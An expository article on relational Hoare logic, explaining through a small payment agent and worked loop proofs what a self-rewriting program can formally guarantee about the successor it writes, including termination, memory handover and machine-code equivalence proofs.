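# Relational postconditions: what a self-rewriting program can promise about its successor

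## Programs, specifications and rewrites

Program verification is the branch of computer science that deals with mathematical proof that a program does what its users want. Usually this involves one program: someone writes down a condition on its results, called a specification, and proves that every result meets it. A program that rewrites itself involves two, the predecessor before the rewrite and the successor after it, and many of the promises we would like to have compare them. For example, we might want the successor never to pay out more than the predecessor would have, or to succeed on every input on which the predecessor succeeded. A relational postcondition is a condition of this kind, one that must hold between the results of two programs that start from related states. Such conditions build on a vocabulary for single programs that is more than fifty years old and requires little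 beyond school algebra.

### States, runs and open choices

A program's state is the list of values that its variables hold at a given moment. A run is one execution of the program from a given starting state. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, treat a run (their word is "computation") simply as the sequence of states that the program goes through. Take these two lines, in which := means "becomes":

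```
x := x + 1
y := 2 * x
```

From the state x = 3, y = 7, the first line leads to x = 4, y = 7. The second line then leads to x = 4, y = 8, where the run ends. No other run from the starting state is possible, so the program is deterministic.

Nondeterminism means that a program or a specification leaves open which of several outcomes occurs. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, gave a very modest example, a program that puts the larger of x and y into m. In a looser notation than his:

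```
either  m := x   (open if x ≥ y)
or      m := y   (open if y ≥ x)
```

When x and y are both 5, the machine may execute either line, and m ends up as 5 either way. In another of Dijkstra's programs, which finds the position of a largest entry in a list, the choice can change the result. For the list 4, 9, 9, it may return the second position or the third, and both are correct. Dijkstra confessed to "a considerable mental resistance" before he could take such programs seriously, because on the hardware he was used to, unrepeatable behaviour was a strong sign of a faulty machine.

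An open choice is not a coin toss. No probabilities come with it. The machine may take the same branch every time, or always the branch that suits the user least, and a proof about the program has to hold regardless. (Programs that draw values at random have proof rules of their own.)

### Hoare triples

In 1949 Alan Turing proposed that a programmer who wants others to check a routine should supply definite assertions about it, each of which they can check separately. Robert Floyd made this a formal method for flowcharts in 1967, as Apt and Olderog recount, and in 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, carried the method over to ordinary program text. The notation that grew out of his article is {P} c {Q}, the Hoare triple. Here c is a program, P is a precondition on the starting state and Q is a postcondition on the final one. The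 triple is true if Q holds at the end of c whenever P held at the start. So

{x = 3} x := x + 1; y := 2 * x {y = 8}

is true, and so is the same program between {x ≥ 0} and {y > x}. The looser sort of condition is the normal one. Hoare expected that assertions would usually not give each variable a particular value but would state general properties of the values and relations between them, which means that one specification typically fits a great many programs.

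His own worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, all numbers being whole and non-negative. With the variables renamed, it runs:

```
q := 0; rem := x
while y ≤ rem do (rem := rem − y; q := q + 1)
```

To divide 7 by 2, the program takes rem through 7, 5, 3 and 1 while q counts from 0 to 3, leaving quotient 3 and remainder 1. The postcondition is that x = rem + y·q and rem < y. The equation holds before the loop begins, when rem is x and q is 0. Each pass subtracts y from rem and adds 1 to q, which preserves the equation because (rem − y) + y·(q + 1) = rem + y·q. The loop stops only when the test y ≤ rem fails, so rem < y at the end. The proof needs no precondition.

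When y = 0, the program never stops, because subtracting 0 leaves rem unchanged and the test always succeeds. The triple is still true, even though its postcondition then requires a remainder smaller than 0, which no state can satisfy. Hoare qualified his notation with "provided that the program successfully terminates", and a run without a final state cannot violate a condition on final states.

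This is partial correctness: every run that starts in a state satisfying P, and that ends, ends in a state satisfying Q. Total correctness is the stronger property that every run starting in a state satisfying P does end, and ends in a state satisfying Q. If DIV stands for the division program and Q for its postcondition, then

- {true} DIV {Q} is true in the partial sense and false in the total sense;
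- {y > 0} DIV {Q} is true in both.

Proving the total version also requires showing that some quantity decreases on each pass and cannot decrease forever. In DIV this quantity is rem. Each pass reduces it by y, which is at least 1, and it cannot fall below 0.

Hoare did not insist on a proof that a program finishes. Apart from endless loops, a run may fail because a number exceeds the machine's range, the storage is too small, or the operating system imposes a time limit, and a proof that excluded these failures would depend on the details of one machine. For such failures, he thought it probably better to prove only that the result is right if the program finishes, and to let the machine give a warning when it abandons a run. Dijkstra looked for preconditions that also guarantee that the program finishes. He defined the weakest precondition as the largest set of starting states from which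 a program is certain to end in a given set of states.

Where one program is about to replace another, the stronger notion seems the right default. Consider this candidate:

```
while true do nothing
p := 1000000
```

The program never reaches its second line, so it satisfies every postcondition in the partial sense, including one that forbids payments of a million. An agent that replaced itself with this program would keep any promise about partial correctness, but it would never do anything again.

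### Programs that write their replacements

In a self-rewrite, a program outputs another program, which then replaces it. This differs slightly from self-modifying code in the older sense, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines as programs that alter their own instructions during execution. In a self-rewrite, the predecessor finishes writing before the successor starts, so both texts are available in between, and anyone can ask then for a proof about the successor or about the pair. The change must also last. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. If the agent adds an instruction to run tests first to its standing prompt, every later run starts from a different program. A reminder that applies only to the current patch is a temporary adjustment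 and leaves the program unchanged.

Many current systems leave the language model unchanged and rewrite what surrounds it. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026), the agent edits a source-code repository that holds its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) starts with a 49-line program around a frozen model and has the model rewrite that program. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) instead has the model write changes to its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and the changed model writes the next change. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), systems do retain useful changes, but existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Even a single rewrite,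 however, raises the problem of what to require of the successor.

These systems currently demand little of a new version. Xu's system and that of Ren and colleagues both replace the old version only if the new one passes a set of automatic checks. Xu's checks require that the edits touch only the agent's own code and notes, change something besides the notes, and stay within a budget of added lines, and that the new version complete a task run with a mock model in place of the real one. The line budget compares the two versions, but only their text. A new version could pass all four of Xu's checks and still behave differently from the old one on every input that matters. Ren and colleagues state explicitly that their checks test whether the successor is in working order, not how capable it is.

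### The payment agent

A payment agent small enough to check by hand makes the problem definite. The agent receives a request r, a whole number from 0 to 100, and a stop flag, which is either set or clear. It pays an amount p, which is never negative. The specification R is that p ≤ r, and that p = 0 if stop is set. R is an absolute specification: a requirement on one program, without mention of any other version. The version now in service, called Old, behaves like this:

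| Stop flag | Request r | What Old pays | Number of inputs | R satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 0 to 50 | r | 51 | yes |
| clear | 51 to 100 | 0 or 50, the choice being open | 50 | yes |
| set | 0 to 90 | 0 | 91 | yes |
| set | 91 to 100 | 50 | 10 | no |

Old always terminates. It satisfies R on an input if every run from that input ends in a payment that meets R, and it does so on 192 of the 202 inputs. The last row of the table shows a defect in which the agent pays out 50 on ten large requests although someone has told it to stop. In the notation of triples, {true} Old {R} is false, but {stop is clear or r ≤ 90} Old {R} is true in the total sense. The precondition of the true triple holds on exactly the 192 inputs where Old satisfies R, so it is the weakest precondition of Old for R.

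In the second row, where r = 60 and stop is clear, Old is certain to pay either 0 or 50, but neither amount is certain, so a customer who requests 60 has no assurance of getting anything. Dijkstra's calculus allows for this. If a deterministic program is certain to establish "A or B" from a given state, then it is certain to establish A or certain to establish B, but this need not be true of a nondeterministic program. R holds here because both possible payments are below 60. If the choice had been between 50 and 70, Old would have failed R on that input, even if it had never paid 70 in years of service.

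Suppose Old is to write its own replacement. Hoare wrote in 1969 that when a program needs modifying, it is always valid to replace a subroutine with another that "satisfies the same criterion of correctness". This rule is sound because the proof of the larger program assumes only that the subroutine meets that criterion. Applied to the agent, the rule would require the successor to satisfy R on all 202 inputs, regardless of what Old does on them.

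This rule would remove the defect, but it would also accept a version that pays 0 whatever the request, because that version satisfies R on all 202 inputs. Nobody would ever receive a payment again. A version that pays every request in full unless stop is set also satisfies R on every input, and it can pay out 100, twice Old's maximum. Yet the rule would reject a successor that repairs the defect for requests from 91 to 95 and is otherwise identical to Old, even though it satisfies R on 197 inputs and does worse than Old on none.

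One could write a better specification than R, but people come to rely on properties of a working program that nobody wrote down, and the program itself may be the only record of them. A comparison with Old would use that record, but it would also include Old's behavior on the ten bad inputs. The agent's owner therefore has to decide what to require of the version that replaces Old.

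## What a relational postcondition says

Suppose the agent's owner requires that the successor never pay more than Old would have paid on the same request. To make this exact, we have to state which starting states count as the same request and which amounts to compare. Both can be written in standard notation, but it is harder to decide what "would have paid" means when Old has a choice.

### The relational judgment

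In *Alignment Completeness for Relational Hoare Logics*, Nagasamudram and Naumann write c | d : R ≈> S for a claim about two programs, c and d. R is a relation between a starting state of c and a starting state of d, and S, the relational postcondition, is a relation between their final states. (This R is unrelated to the agent's specification, which was also called R.) The claim is true if, whenever a run of c and a run of d start in states that R relates and both runs end, they end in states that S relates. A prime marks the variables of the second program, so p is what c pays and p′ is what d pays.

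With New as the name of the candidate successor, the owner's requirement becomes

Old | New : r = r′ and stop = stop′ ≈> p′ ≤ p

The formula means that whenever a run of Old and a run of New start with the same request and the same stop flag, and both end, New has paid no more than Old. R and S correspond to the precondition and postcondition of a Hoare triple, except that each covers two states at once.

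The same form fits many other comparisons. *Thirty-seven years of relational Hoare logic* (Naumann, 2020) compares a program that computes the factorial of x with one that computes 2 to the power x. From equal inputs above 3, the factorial program always ends with the larger number (24 against 16 when x is 4). R can also be a relation other than equality. To express that a larger input never gives a smaller output, we compare a program with itself, let R be x ≤ x′ and let S be z ≤ z′, where z is the output.

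### What the rewriting step owes

The judgment compares two programs that already exist, but in a self-rewrite Old has to produce one of them. Let REWRITE be the part of Old that does this, and suppose it leaves the text of the new program in a variable called next. An ordinary Hoare triple can then describe REWRITE:

{true} REWRITE {Old | next : r = r′ and stop = stop′ ≈> p′ ≤ p}

A run of REWRITE ends in a single state, with a single text in next. Whether that state satisfies the postcondition depends on what the text would do on all 202 inputs and, on each input, on every open choice in either program. The division program's postcondition was much easier to check, since it took only a multiplication, an addition and a comparison. For an agent this small, one could still try every input. If requests could be any whole number, trying inputs would never be enough, and the writer would have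 to supply a proof about the text. The next section gives the rules for such proofs.

Programmers know the reverse case, in which a program receives another program. Naumann recalls an example from a 1983 paper by Nissim Francez, in which a numerical integration routine may require that the procedure it receives never return a smaller output for a larger input. This is a claim about pairs of the procedure's runs, and the routine can assume it. REWRITE hands over a program, so it has to establish such a claim.

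### Which runs to compare

Let New be an exact copy of Old. For r = 60 with stop clear, each program pays either 0 or 50. The definition above covers all pairs of runs, including one in which Old pays 0 and New pays 50. The judgment requires 50 ≤ 0, so it is false. The same happens on all 50 inputs where Old has a choice. Under this reading, Old does not pay "no more" than itself, and REWRITE could not even return its own text unchanged.

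Comparing all pairs sets the successor's most generous run against the predecessor's least generous one. A successor that finishes can then pass only if, whenever stop is clear, it pays nothing on requests above 50. A very cautious owner might want that, but it is hardly what most people would mean by the requirement. There are two weaker readings:

- Each new run has an old match. For every run of New, some run of Old from the same input paid at least as much.
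- Each old run has a new match. For every run of Old, some run of New from the same input pays no more.

Logicians write ∀∀ ("for all, for all") for the comparison of all pairs and ∀∃ ("for all, there exists") for either kind of matching. *Alignment complete relational Hoare logics for some and all* (2023) uses a separate symbol for ∀∃ judgments and notes that most formal work has dealt with ∀∀, which captures many requirements for deterministic programs. If both programs are deterministic and always finish, ∀∀ and ∀∃ are equivalent, because each program has exactly one run per input.

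For the payment agent it matters a great deal. The table tests p′ ≤ p on five candidates.

| Candidate successor | All pairs | Each new run has an old match | Each old run has a new match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: identical to Old | fails | passes | passes |
| Steady: like Old, but always pays 50 on requests above 50 when stop is clear | fails | passes | fails |
| Gamble: like Old, but pays either 0 or the full r on those requests | fails | fails | passes |
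| Zero: always pays 0 | passes | passes | passes |
| Loop: never finishes | passes | passes | fails |

A spending limit should require that each new run has a matching old run. New may then pay up to the most that Old could have paid, so Steady passes and Gamble fails. The opposite direction, in which each old run has a matching new run, would be unsafe here. It accepts Gamble, which can pay out 100, because Gamble could also have paid 0. That direction is useful for promising that the successor keeps the predecessor's abilities. With p′ = p in place of p′ ≤ p, it means that New can still make every payment that Old could make. Even this is a weak promise, since an open choice may go the same way every time and New may never make a payment that it can make.

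Equality is also useful in the direction that suits spending limits. *Encode the ∀∃ Relational Hoare Logic into Standard Hoare Logic* (2025) gives a small example in which one program sets x to 0 or 1 and another sets y to 0, 1 or 2. Every run of the first program has a matching run of the second with x = y, but equality doesn't hold for every pair of runs, since x can be 0 when y is 2. This kind of matching is the core of refinement, which has its own section.

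Zero passes every test in the table, because no payment is below 0. To protect customers, the owner has to add a lower limit, requiring that when stop is clear, each new run has an old match that paid no more than New pays. Together the two limits force New to pay exactly r on requests up to 50 and between 0 and 50 on larger ones. Without the restriction to starting states where stop is clear, New would have to pay 50 on the ten requests where Old pays out despite the stop flag.

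### Successors that never finish

Loop passes two of the three tests in the table without paying anybody, and would also pass the new lower limit. The all-pairs judgment covers only pairs in which both runs end, and Loop's runs never end, so Loop satisfies every all-pairs postcondition, including p′ = p + 1,000,000. It also satisfies every requirement that each new run have an old match, because it has no finished runs to match. Similarly, a single program that never ends satisfies every postcondition under partial correctness.

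With two programs the gap has a second side. If the predecessor never finishes on some input, the all-pairs judgment puts no restriction at all on what the successor does there. The division program ran forever when y was 0, so a successor could return any quotient for y = 0 and still satisfy every all-pairs postcondition. (Such empty comparisons cause further trouble in chains of rewrites.)

The remedy is a separate claim about termination. Naumann lists two that compare programs:

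- Relative termination: from related starting states, if the predecessor has a run that ends, so does the successor. This excludes Loop, but it accepts a program that may either pay or hang, the choice being open.
- Mutual termination: the successor can run forever exactly where the predecessor can. Old always finishes, so New would always have to finish too. But a successor to the division program would have to be able to hang when y is 0, which preserves the fault.

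For a self-rewrite, it seems better to require that every run of the successor ends on any input where every run of the predecessor ends. This rules out a successor that hangs on only some runs of such an input, and it still lets the successor fix an endless loop in the predecessor.

### Equivalence and invariants

Equivalence is the most familiar relation between two versions of a program. For deterministic programs, Nagasamudram and Naumann obtain it from the judgment by setting both R and S to the identity, so equal starting states lead to equal final states. Equivalence is therefore one relational postcondition among many. It is also symmetric, unlike "pays no more", which becomes the opposite promise when Old and New are swapped.

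Equivalence is usually too strict for a program that is supposed to improve. Shen and Bazzi (2015), in *A Formal Study on Backward Compatible Dynamic Software Updates*, point out that requiring equivalence rules out bug fixes, new functions and even clearer messages to users. They looked for broader classes of change that old users could tolerate, such as accepting additional input values or stopping on an error. These classes covered an average of 32% of the program changes they studied.

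Bug fixes remained awkward for relational postconditions, because the old program usually has to serve as the specification, bugs included. Yi, Qi and colleagues (2014) likewise observe in *Software Change Contracts* that few people formally record what they expect of a program. The requirement that New pay no more than Old allows a fix for the ten bad inputs only because Old pays too much on them. If Old had instead wrongly refused ten valid requests, the requirement would have forbidden the fix.

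An invariant, by contrast, is a condition that holds throughout a run of one program, like the equation in the division loop. "The day's payments never exceed 1,000" is an invariant, and anyone with the log can check whether the agent has kept to it so far. Nobody can tell from the log whether New pays more than Old would have, because Old no longer answers requests once New is in service. Comparing this month's total with Old's total last month does not help if the requests were different. One could run Old alongside New, but each run would show only one of the payments Old might have made.

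### Handing over memory

So far the agent has had nothing to remember. Suppose now that both versions obey the daily limit of 1,000. Old stores the amount already spent today, in a variable called spent, and New stores the amount still available, in a variable called left. If New takes over in the middle of the day, someone has to convert the one into the other, and R has to include the conversion:

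r = r′ and stop = stop′ and left′ = 1000 − spent

A careless handover might copy the number unchanged. With 900 already spent, New would start with 900 available instead of 100, and the day's payments could reach 1,800. Each version is correct if it starts in the morning, so proving each one correct on its own would not reveal the mistake.

A correct conversion covers only the moment of the handover. Suppose New then refuses a request on which Old would have paid 50. New now has 50 more available than Old would have had. Late in the day, when Old would have reached its limit, New may still pay 50 on a request. That is more than Old would have paid on that request, even though the two totals are equal. The owner therefore has to decide whether "no more" applies to each request or to the whole day. For the comparison to continue from one request to the next, S must relate the two memories as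 well as the two payments.

The same problem arises in dynamic software updating, which means changing a program while it is running. Shen and Bazzi describe the handover as a function that maps the old program's internal state and current position in the code to a state and position in the new program. Anything outside the program stays as it is, so if Old has just paid out 50 against the stop flag, no successor can undo the payment. Cazzola and Jalili's *Dodging Unsafe Update Points in Java Dynamic Software Updating Systems* shows why the position matters, with an example in which the old version opens a file in its second step and the new version opens it in its first. If the update arrives between the two steps, neither version opens the file, and the program crashes.

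Gupta, Jalote and Barua (1996), in *A formal framework for on-line software version change*, proposed reachability as a general test for such updates. An update is valid if the updated program eventually reaches some state that the new version could have reached from a fresh start. They also proved that no algorithm can decide this in every case. Suppose the handover sends New into code that it never enters after a fresh start, and that this code runs an arbitrary program before returning to New's normal beginning. The update is then valid exactly if the arbitrary program finishes, and no algorithm can decide that for all programs. It may still be possible to find a proof for a particular update.

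Reachability is also a doubtful definition of a correct update. *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates* (Hayden, Magill and colleagues, 2012) discusses a file server whose new version limits the number of connections from one host. If a host already has more connections than the limit and keeps them open, the updated server never reaches a state of the new version. Under reachability this update is invalid even though the server serves everyone properly, while an update that cuts off every user would be valid.

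Hayden and colleagues concluded that programmers should specify what each program's clients may expect. For example, a client that stores a value in a database and looks it up after other operations must still find it, no matter when the update occurs. To check such expectations, they merged the old version, the new version and the conversion code into a single program that may switch versions at any permitted point. They proved that this program can violate a stated expectation if and only if the real update can.

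The researchers tried the method on two small programs and on six successive updates of Redis, a widely used database with about 12,000 lines of code. Four of the six updates needed conversion code. Checking a merged program took about four times as long as checking one version, and it exposed a crash they had accidentally introduced into one of their own conversions. The evidence for Redis is weaker than a proof because the tool that could guarantee correctness could not handle a program of that size, and the other tool examined only a limited set of the operations that might come between storing a value and looking it up.

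A merged run is Old followed by New, with no second run for comparison. The method could show that the agent's daily limit still holds after the handover, but not whether New pays more than Old would have.

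## Proving a relation between two programs with relational Hoare logic

Relational Hoare logic is a set of rules for proving claims about two programs from their texts, such as the claim that New never pays more than Old. Like Hoare's logic for single programs, it breaks a claim about whole programs into claims about their parts, but each part pairs a piece of the old text with a piece of the new text.

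Francez's 1983 paper already contained many of the rules, but it attracted little notice. Naumann had owned a reprint since the 1980s but came to appreciate it only decades later. Benton (2004) introduced the name "relational Hoare logic" in *Simple Relational Correctness Proofs for Static Analyses and Program Transformations* and used the logic to justify changes that compilers make to speed programs up, such as moving a calculation out of a loop if its result is the same on every pass. Compilers can also delete useless steps, for example by shortening `z := x; y := z` to `z := x` if no later code uses y. The relational judgment is that if x = x′ at the start, then z = z′ at the end, with no condition on y.

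### The main rules

Let c and d be pieces of the old program, c′ and d′ pieces of the new one, and e and e′ the tests that select a branch or keep a loop going. The central rules are these:

- Assignment. x := e | x′ := e′ : R₀ ≈> R, where R₀ is R with e in place of x and e′ in place of x′.
- Sequence. If c | c′ : R ≈> Q and d | d′ : Q ≈> S, then c; d | c′; d′ : R ≈> S.
- Conditional. Let e select c or d, and let e′ select c′ or d′. To prove R ≈> S for the two conditionals, prove it for all four pairs of branches, assuming in each case the test results that lead there. If R implies that e and e′ agree, only c | c′ and d | d′ remain.
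- Loop. Suppose that Inv implies that e and e′ agree, and that c | c′ : Inv and e and e′ ≈> Inv. Then while e do c | while e′ do c′ : Inv ≈> Inv and not e and not e′.
- Consequence. If c | c′ : R ≈> S, and P implies R, and S implies T, then c | c′ : P ≈> T.

The assignment rule has no premises and obtains the precondition from the postcondition. For example, if the postcondition is x′ ≤ x and the assignments are x := x + 2 on the left and x′ := x′ + 1 on the right, the precondition is x′ + 1 ≤ x + 2. In the loop rule, Inv is an invariant that relates two states instead of describing one.

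Where the two programs differ in structure, one-sided rules let one program take a step while the other executes skip, a command that does nothing. For an assignment on the left, x := e | skip : R₀ ≈> R holds if R₀ is R with e in place of x, and a symmetric rule covers assignments on the right. If only the old program has a conditional at some point, we compare each of its branches with the whole corresponding piece of the new program. A proof may also divide the starting states into cases and pair the steps differently in each.

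### A proof in full

Suppose Old adds up a customer's fees, which it finds in a list a of length n:

```
i := 0; s := 0
while i < n do (s := s + a[i]; i := i + 1)
```

The successor caps each fee:

```
i := 0; s := 0
while i < n do (s := s + min(a[i], cap); i := i + 1)
```

We want to prove that from n = n′ and a = a′ the two programs end with s′ ≤ s. For the fees 30, 80 and 20 and a cap of 50, the runs look like this:

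| Passes completed | i and i′ | s | s′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 2 | 110 | 80 |
| 3 | 3 | 130 | 100 |

The invariant is i = i′ and s′ ≤ s, which holds in every row. Neither program assigns to n or a, so n = n′ and a = a′ stay true. A further rule, the frame rule, lets a proof carry such facts along. The proof has four steps.

1. The first assignments set i, i′, s and s′ to 0. The assignment rule turns the invariant into 0 = 0 and 0 ≤ 0, which is true.
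2. The tests i < n and i′ < n′ agree, because i = i′ and n = n′.
3. For the loop bodies we work backwards from the invariant. The last pair of assignments turns it into i + 1 = i′ + 1 and s′ ≤ s. The pair before that turns it into i + 1 = i′ + 1 and s′ + min(a′[i′], cap) ≤ s + a[i]. We have to derive this from the invariant. The equation is immediate. For the inequality, a′[i′] and a[i] are the same fee, and the smaller of a fee and the cap is never more than the fee. Since s′ ≤ s held before, it still holds after each side has added its amount.
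4. The loop rule now says that the invariant holds when both loops have finished. The consequence rule drops i = i′ and leaves s′ ≤ s.

The argument covers lists of any length and any cap, even a negative one. It never says what either total is.

Separate proofs would need a description of each total. In ordinary Hoare logic, one would first show that the old loop ends with s = a[0] + … + a[n−1] and that the new loop ends with the corresponding sum of capped fees. Each loop would need its own invariant describing the sum so far. One would then have to prove that if every term of one sum is at most the matching term of the other, the first total is at most the second. That proof goes through the terms in order and repeats the comparison in step 3. Looser descriptions of the totals hardly help, because the totals are equal when no fee exceeds the cap, and any bound between them must then be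 exact. The extra work is modest for a sum, but it could be most of the work for an agent whose results nobody knows how to express as a formula.

### When the loops fall out of step

Now let the successor handle two fees on each pass:

```
i := 0; s := 0
while i < n do
    s := s + min(a[i], cap); i := i + 1
    if i < n then (s := s + min(a[i], cap); i := i + 1)
```

The test in the middle handles lists of odd length. The claim s′ ≤ s still holds, but the proof fails. After one pass each on the same three fees, the old loop has i = 1 and s = 30, while the new loop has i = 2 and s = 80, so both halves of the invariant are false. The problem is the alignment of the runs, meaning which steps of one program we pair with which steps of the other. Each new pass should be paired with two old ones.

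One remedy is to rewrite the old loop for the purposes of the proof. For any test e and body c, the loop "while e do c" does exactly the same work as

```
while e do (c; if e then c)
```

After this change the two programs have the same structure. The invariant i = i′ and s′ ≤ s holds at the start of each pass and again at the middle test, so the two programs' tests agree at both points. The proof for each half of the loop body then needs only the calculation in step 3.

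The other remedy leaves both texts alone and uses a more flexible loop rule, which Lennart Beringer formulated. The prover chooses two extra conditions. Left says when the old loop makes a pass alone, and Right says when the new loop does. The premises are:

- A pass of the old loop alone preserves the invariant if Left holds and the old test is true.
- A pass of the new loop alone preserves it if Right holds and the new test is true.
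- A joint pass preserves it if both tests are true and neither Left nor Right holds.
- Whenever the invariant holds, either the tests agree, or Left holds and the old test is true, or Right holds and the new test is true.

For the fees, let Left be i′ = i + 1 and let Right be false. The invariant has to allow for the moment when the new loop is one fee ahead:

(i = i′ and s′ ≤ s) or (i′ = i + 1 and i < n and s′ ≤ s + a[i])

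A joint pass starts with the loops level. The old loop adds one fee and the new loop adds two, so the new total can exceed the old one by at most the fee that the old loop has yet to add. The old loop then adds that fee in a pass alone, and the loops are level again. If only one fee is left, both loops add it in a joint pass and stay level. When both loops have finished, i < n is false, so the new loop cannot be ahead, and therefore s′ ≤ s.

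This proof needs a more complicated invariant than the one with the rewritten loop, because the invariant has to describe a half-finished comparison, but it allows the pairing to depend on data. *Alignment complete relational Hoare logics for some and all* compares two loops, one that does useful work only on every second pass and one that does so only on every third. Unrolling can align such loops, but not if an input determines how many passes separate the useful ones.

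### Product programs

One can also write the pairing down as a single program. For the first version of the capped loop it is

```
i := 0; i′ := 0; s := 0; s′ := 0
while i < n do
    assert i′ < n′
    s := s + a[i];  s′ := s′ + min(a′[i′], cap)
    i := i + 1;  i′ := i′ + 1
assert not (i′ < n′)
```

A program like this, whose runs represent pairs of runs, is called a product program. Any method for proving ordinary Hoare triples can handle it, as Francez observed. If both halves come from the same program, the construction is usually called self-composition. Gilles Barthe and colleagues coined that term in 2004, when they rediscovered the idea for proving that a program does not leak secrets.

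The prover has to verify the two assertions, which ensure that the loops start and stop together. Without such a check, a product may miss some pairs of runs. For example, the product of the old loop and the successor that handles two fees on each pass might allow only joint passes. On the list 30, 80, 20, the new loop finishes after two passes while the old one still has a fee to add. The product gets stuck and never reaches a state in which both programs have finished, so it satisfies every postcondition for this list. Naumann calls a product adequate if it covers all pairs of runs. A checker that accepts a pairing from the program that wrote the successor must require a proof of adequacy, because otherwise the pairing could be used to prove any postcondition. The last premise of Beringer's rule provides this proof.

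The simplest product program runs the whole old program and then the whole new one on a separate copy of the variables. Naumann gives the rule that if c and c′ have no variables in common and {R} c; c′ {S} is true, then c | c′ : R ≈> S holds.

This one rule makes the logic complete in Stephen Cook's sense, meaning that it can prove every true judgment, provided that the necessary facts about numbers and other data can be stated and are available. When the two programs have separate copies of the variables, a relation between their states is a condition on one larger state. The judgment then becomes an ordinary triple, and Hoare's logic is complete for those.

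The result is less useful than it sounds because, after the old program finishes and before the new one starts, a condition has to record everything about the old program's outcome that the comparison will need. Francez says it may have to "remember everything". Banerjee, Nagasamudram and Naumann (2022), in *Making Relational Hoare Logic Alignment Complete*, note that this may require a full description of what the old program computes, even when the two programs are identical. Comparing identical programs step by step needs only the invariant that all variables agree. A logic whose only relational rule is the sequential product would still pass Cook's test, although it offers no way to use the similarity of two versions.

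Naumann proposed a stricter test, alignment completeness, where "alignment" refers to runs of the two programs, not to AI alignment. The test uses a machine whose state pairs a state of the old program with a state of the new one. Conditions on the pair determine whether the old program, the new program or both take the next step. To prove something with this machine, one attaches a relation to each pair of positions in the two program texts and checks that every step from a state satisfying its relation leads to a state satisfying the next one. A logic is alignment complete if it can reproduce every proof of this kind with essentially the same relations.

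*Alignment complete relational Hoare logics for some and all* proves this for a general class of such machines. The proof adds a variable to each program to record its current position, and rewrites the program as one loop that looks up the position and executes the command there. One use of Beringer's rule then covers the whole comparison, and a final step removes the added variable. Besides consequence and a few bookkeeping rules, the logic needs only one-sided rules for single commands, two-sided rules for sequences, conditionals and loops, and a rule for replacing a program with an equivalent one. For proofs by hand, the paper recommends rewriting as little as possible.

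The theorem guarantees that a prover who has found a good pairing can use it in the logic, but does not help find one. Francez asked for a general account of when a direct comparison is simpler than two separate proofs, and in 2020 Naumann described that problem as still open.

### Finding a matching run

The rules so far prove claims about all pairs of runs. Even a copy of the payment agent fails the spending limit if the limit must hold for every pair. *Alignment complete relational Hoare logics for some and all* therefore adds a second logic for proving that every run of the left program has a matching run of the right program. For a spending limit, New is the left program and Old is the right.

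A proof in this logic can discard runs of the right program that do not match and then prove the relation for all the remaining pairs, instead of constructing the match. This is sound if it never excludes a run on the left and always leaves at least one run on the right. For the copy, with a request of 60, we keep only the runs in which Old makes the same choice as New. There is always such a run, so the proof succeeds. The candidate called Gamble may pay 60 on this request. No run of Old pays that much, so the logic does not permit discarding the runs that pay less, because none would be left.

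Loops on the right need an extra argument, because a run that never finishes cannot be a match. In one of the paper's examples, the left run may pick any number x that is at least a given value, low. The right run starts at low and adds 1 on each pass, and whether it continues depends on a freely chosen variable b. The proof keeps only the choices in which b equals the remaining distance to x. This distance shrinks by 1 on each pass, and at 0 the loop stops with the two numbers equal. The proof follows the left run to its end first, because the right run has to match its result. The second logic is alignment complete as well, for machines that can discard runs in this way.

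### Machine code in Amazon's cryptography library

Textbook languages make it easy to give each program its own variables, but a processor has one fixed set of registers, and programs are stored in memory as data. Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, developed a logic for machine code and tried it on s2n-bignum, a library for arithmetic on very large whole numbers that Amazon uses in its encryption software. The library is written in Arm and x86 assembly, and some routines have two versions, a fast one that is hard to verify and a slower one that is easier to verify.

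Their judgment relates two complete machine states and specifies how many steps each program takes. The step counts matter because a machine-code program can reach its last instruction, jump back, and reach it again with different values. Suppose a register holds 2 on one visit and 3 on the next. Then "the program reaches this point with 2" and "the program reaches this point with 3" are both true, but the register never holds both values at once. When the claim includes the number of steps, two proven postconditions always hold together. However, the step counts make it harder to handle nondeterministic programs whose runs differ in length.

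The researchers first proved for two routines that the running time reveals nothing about secret data. They did this by showing that two runs with the same public inputs access the same memory addresses and take the same branches, in the same order. They also proved that 15 pairs of routines are equivalent. Here is the effort in lines of proof:

| Result | Lines of proof |
|---|---|
| Copying a number (16 instructions): correctness | 180 |
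| Same routine: timing, by comparing two runs | 276 |
| Same routine: timing, by describing one run exactly | 245 |
| Same routine: correctness and timing together, from one run | 277 |
| Modular inversion (1,033 instructions): correctness | 2,303 |
| Same routine: correctness and timing together, from one run | 2,633 |
| Equivalence of 15 pairs of routines | about 19,000 |

Reasoning about a single run was a shorter way to prove the timing claim than comparing two runs. The exact list of the copying routine's memory accesses and branches was short enough to write out, and the same proof could also establish that the routine was correct. Pairing runs is most useful when an exact description is hard to obtain.

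The team produced the fast routines by replacing scalar multiplications with vector instructions, reordering instructions with a constraint solver, and removing unnecessary memory accesses. For small local changes, the prover marks which stretches of code have changed. Where the code is unchanged, the proof executes both versions in step and gives each shared result a single name. Where it differs, the proof executes the two versions separately and compares the results. For reordered code, the prover supplies a map from each instruction to its new place.

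A theorem then establishes that if the old routine is correct and the new one is equivalent to it, the new one is correct too, so its arithmetic needs no separate proof. The theorem requires, among other conditions, that every starting state of the new routine correspond to some starting state of the old one. Otherwise there might be no old run from which to infer anything about the new one.

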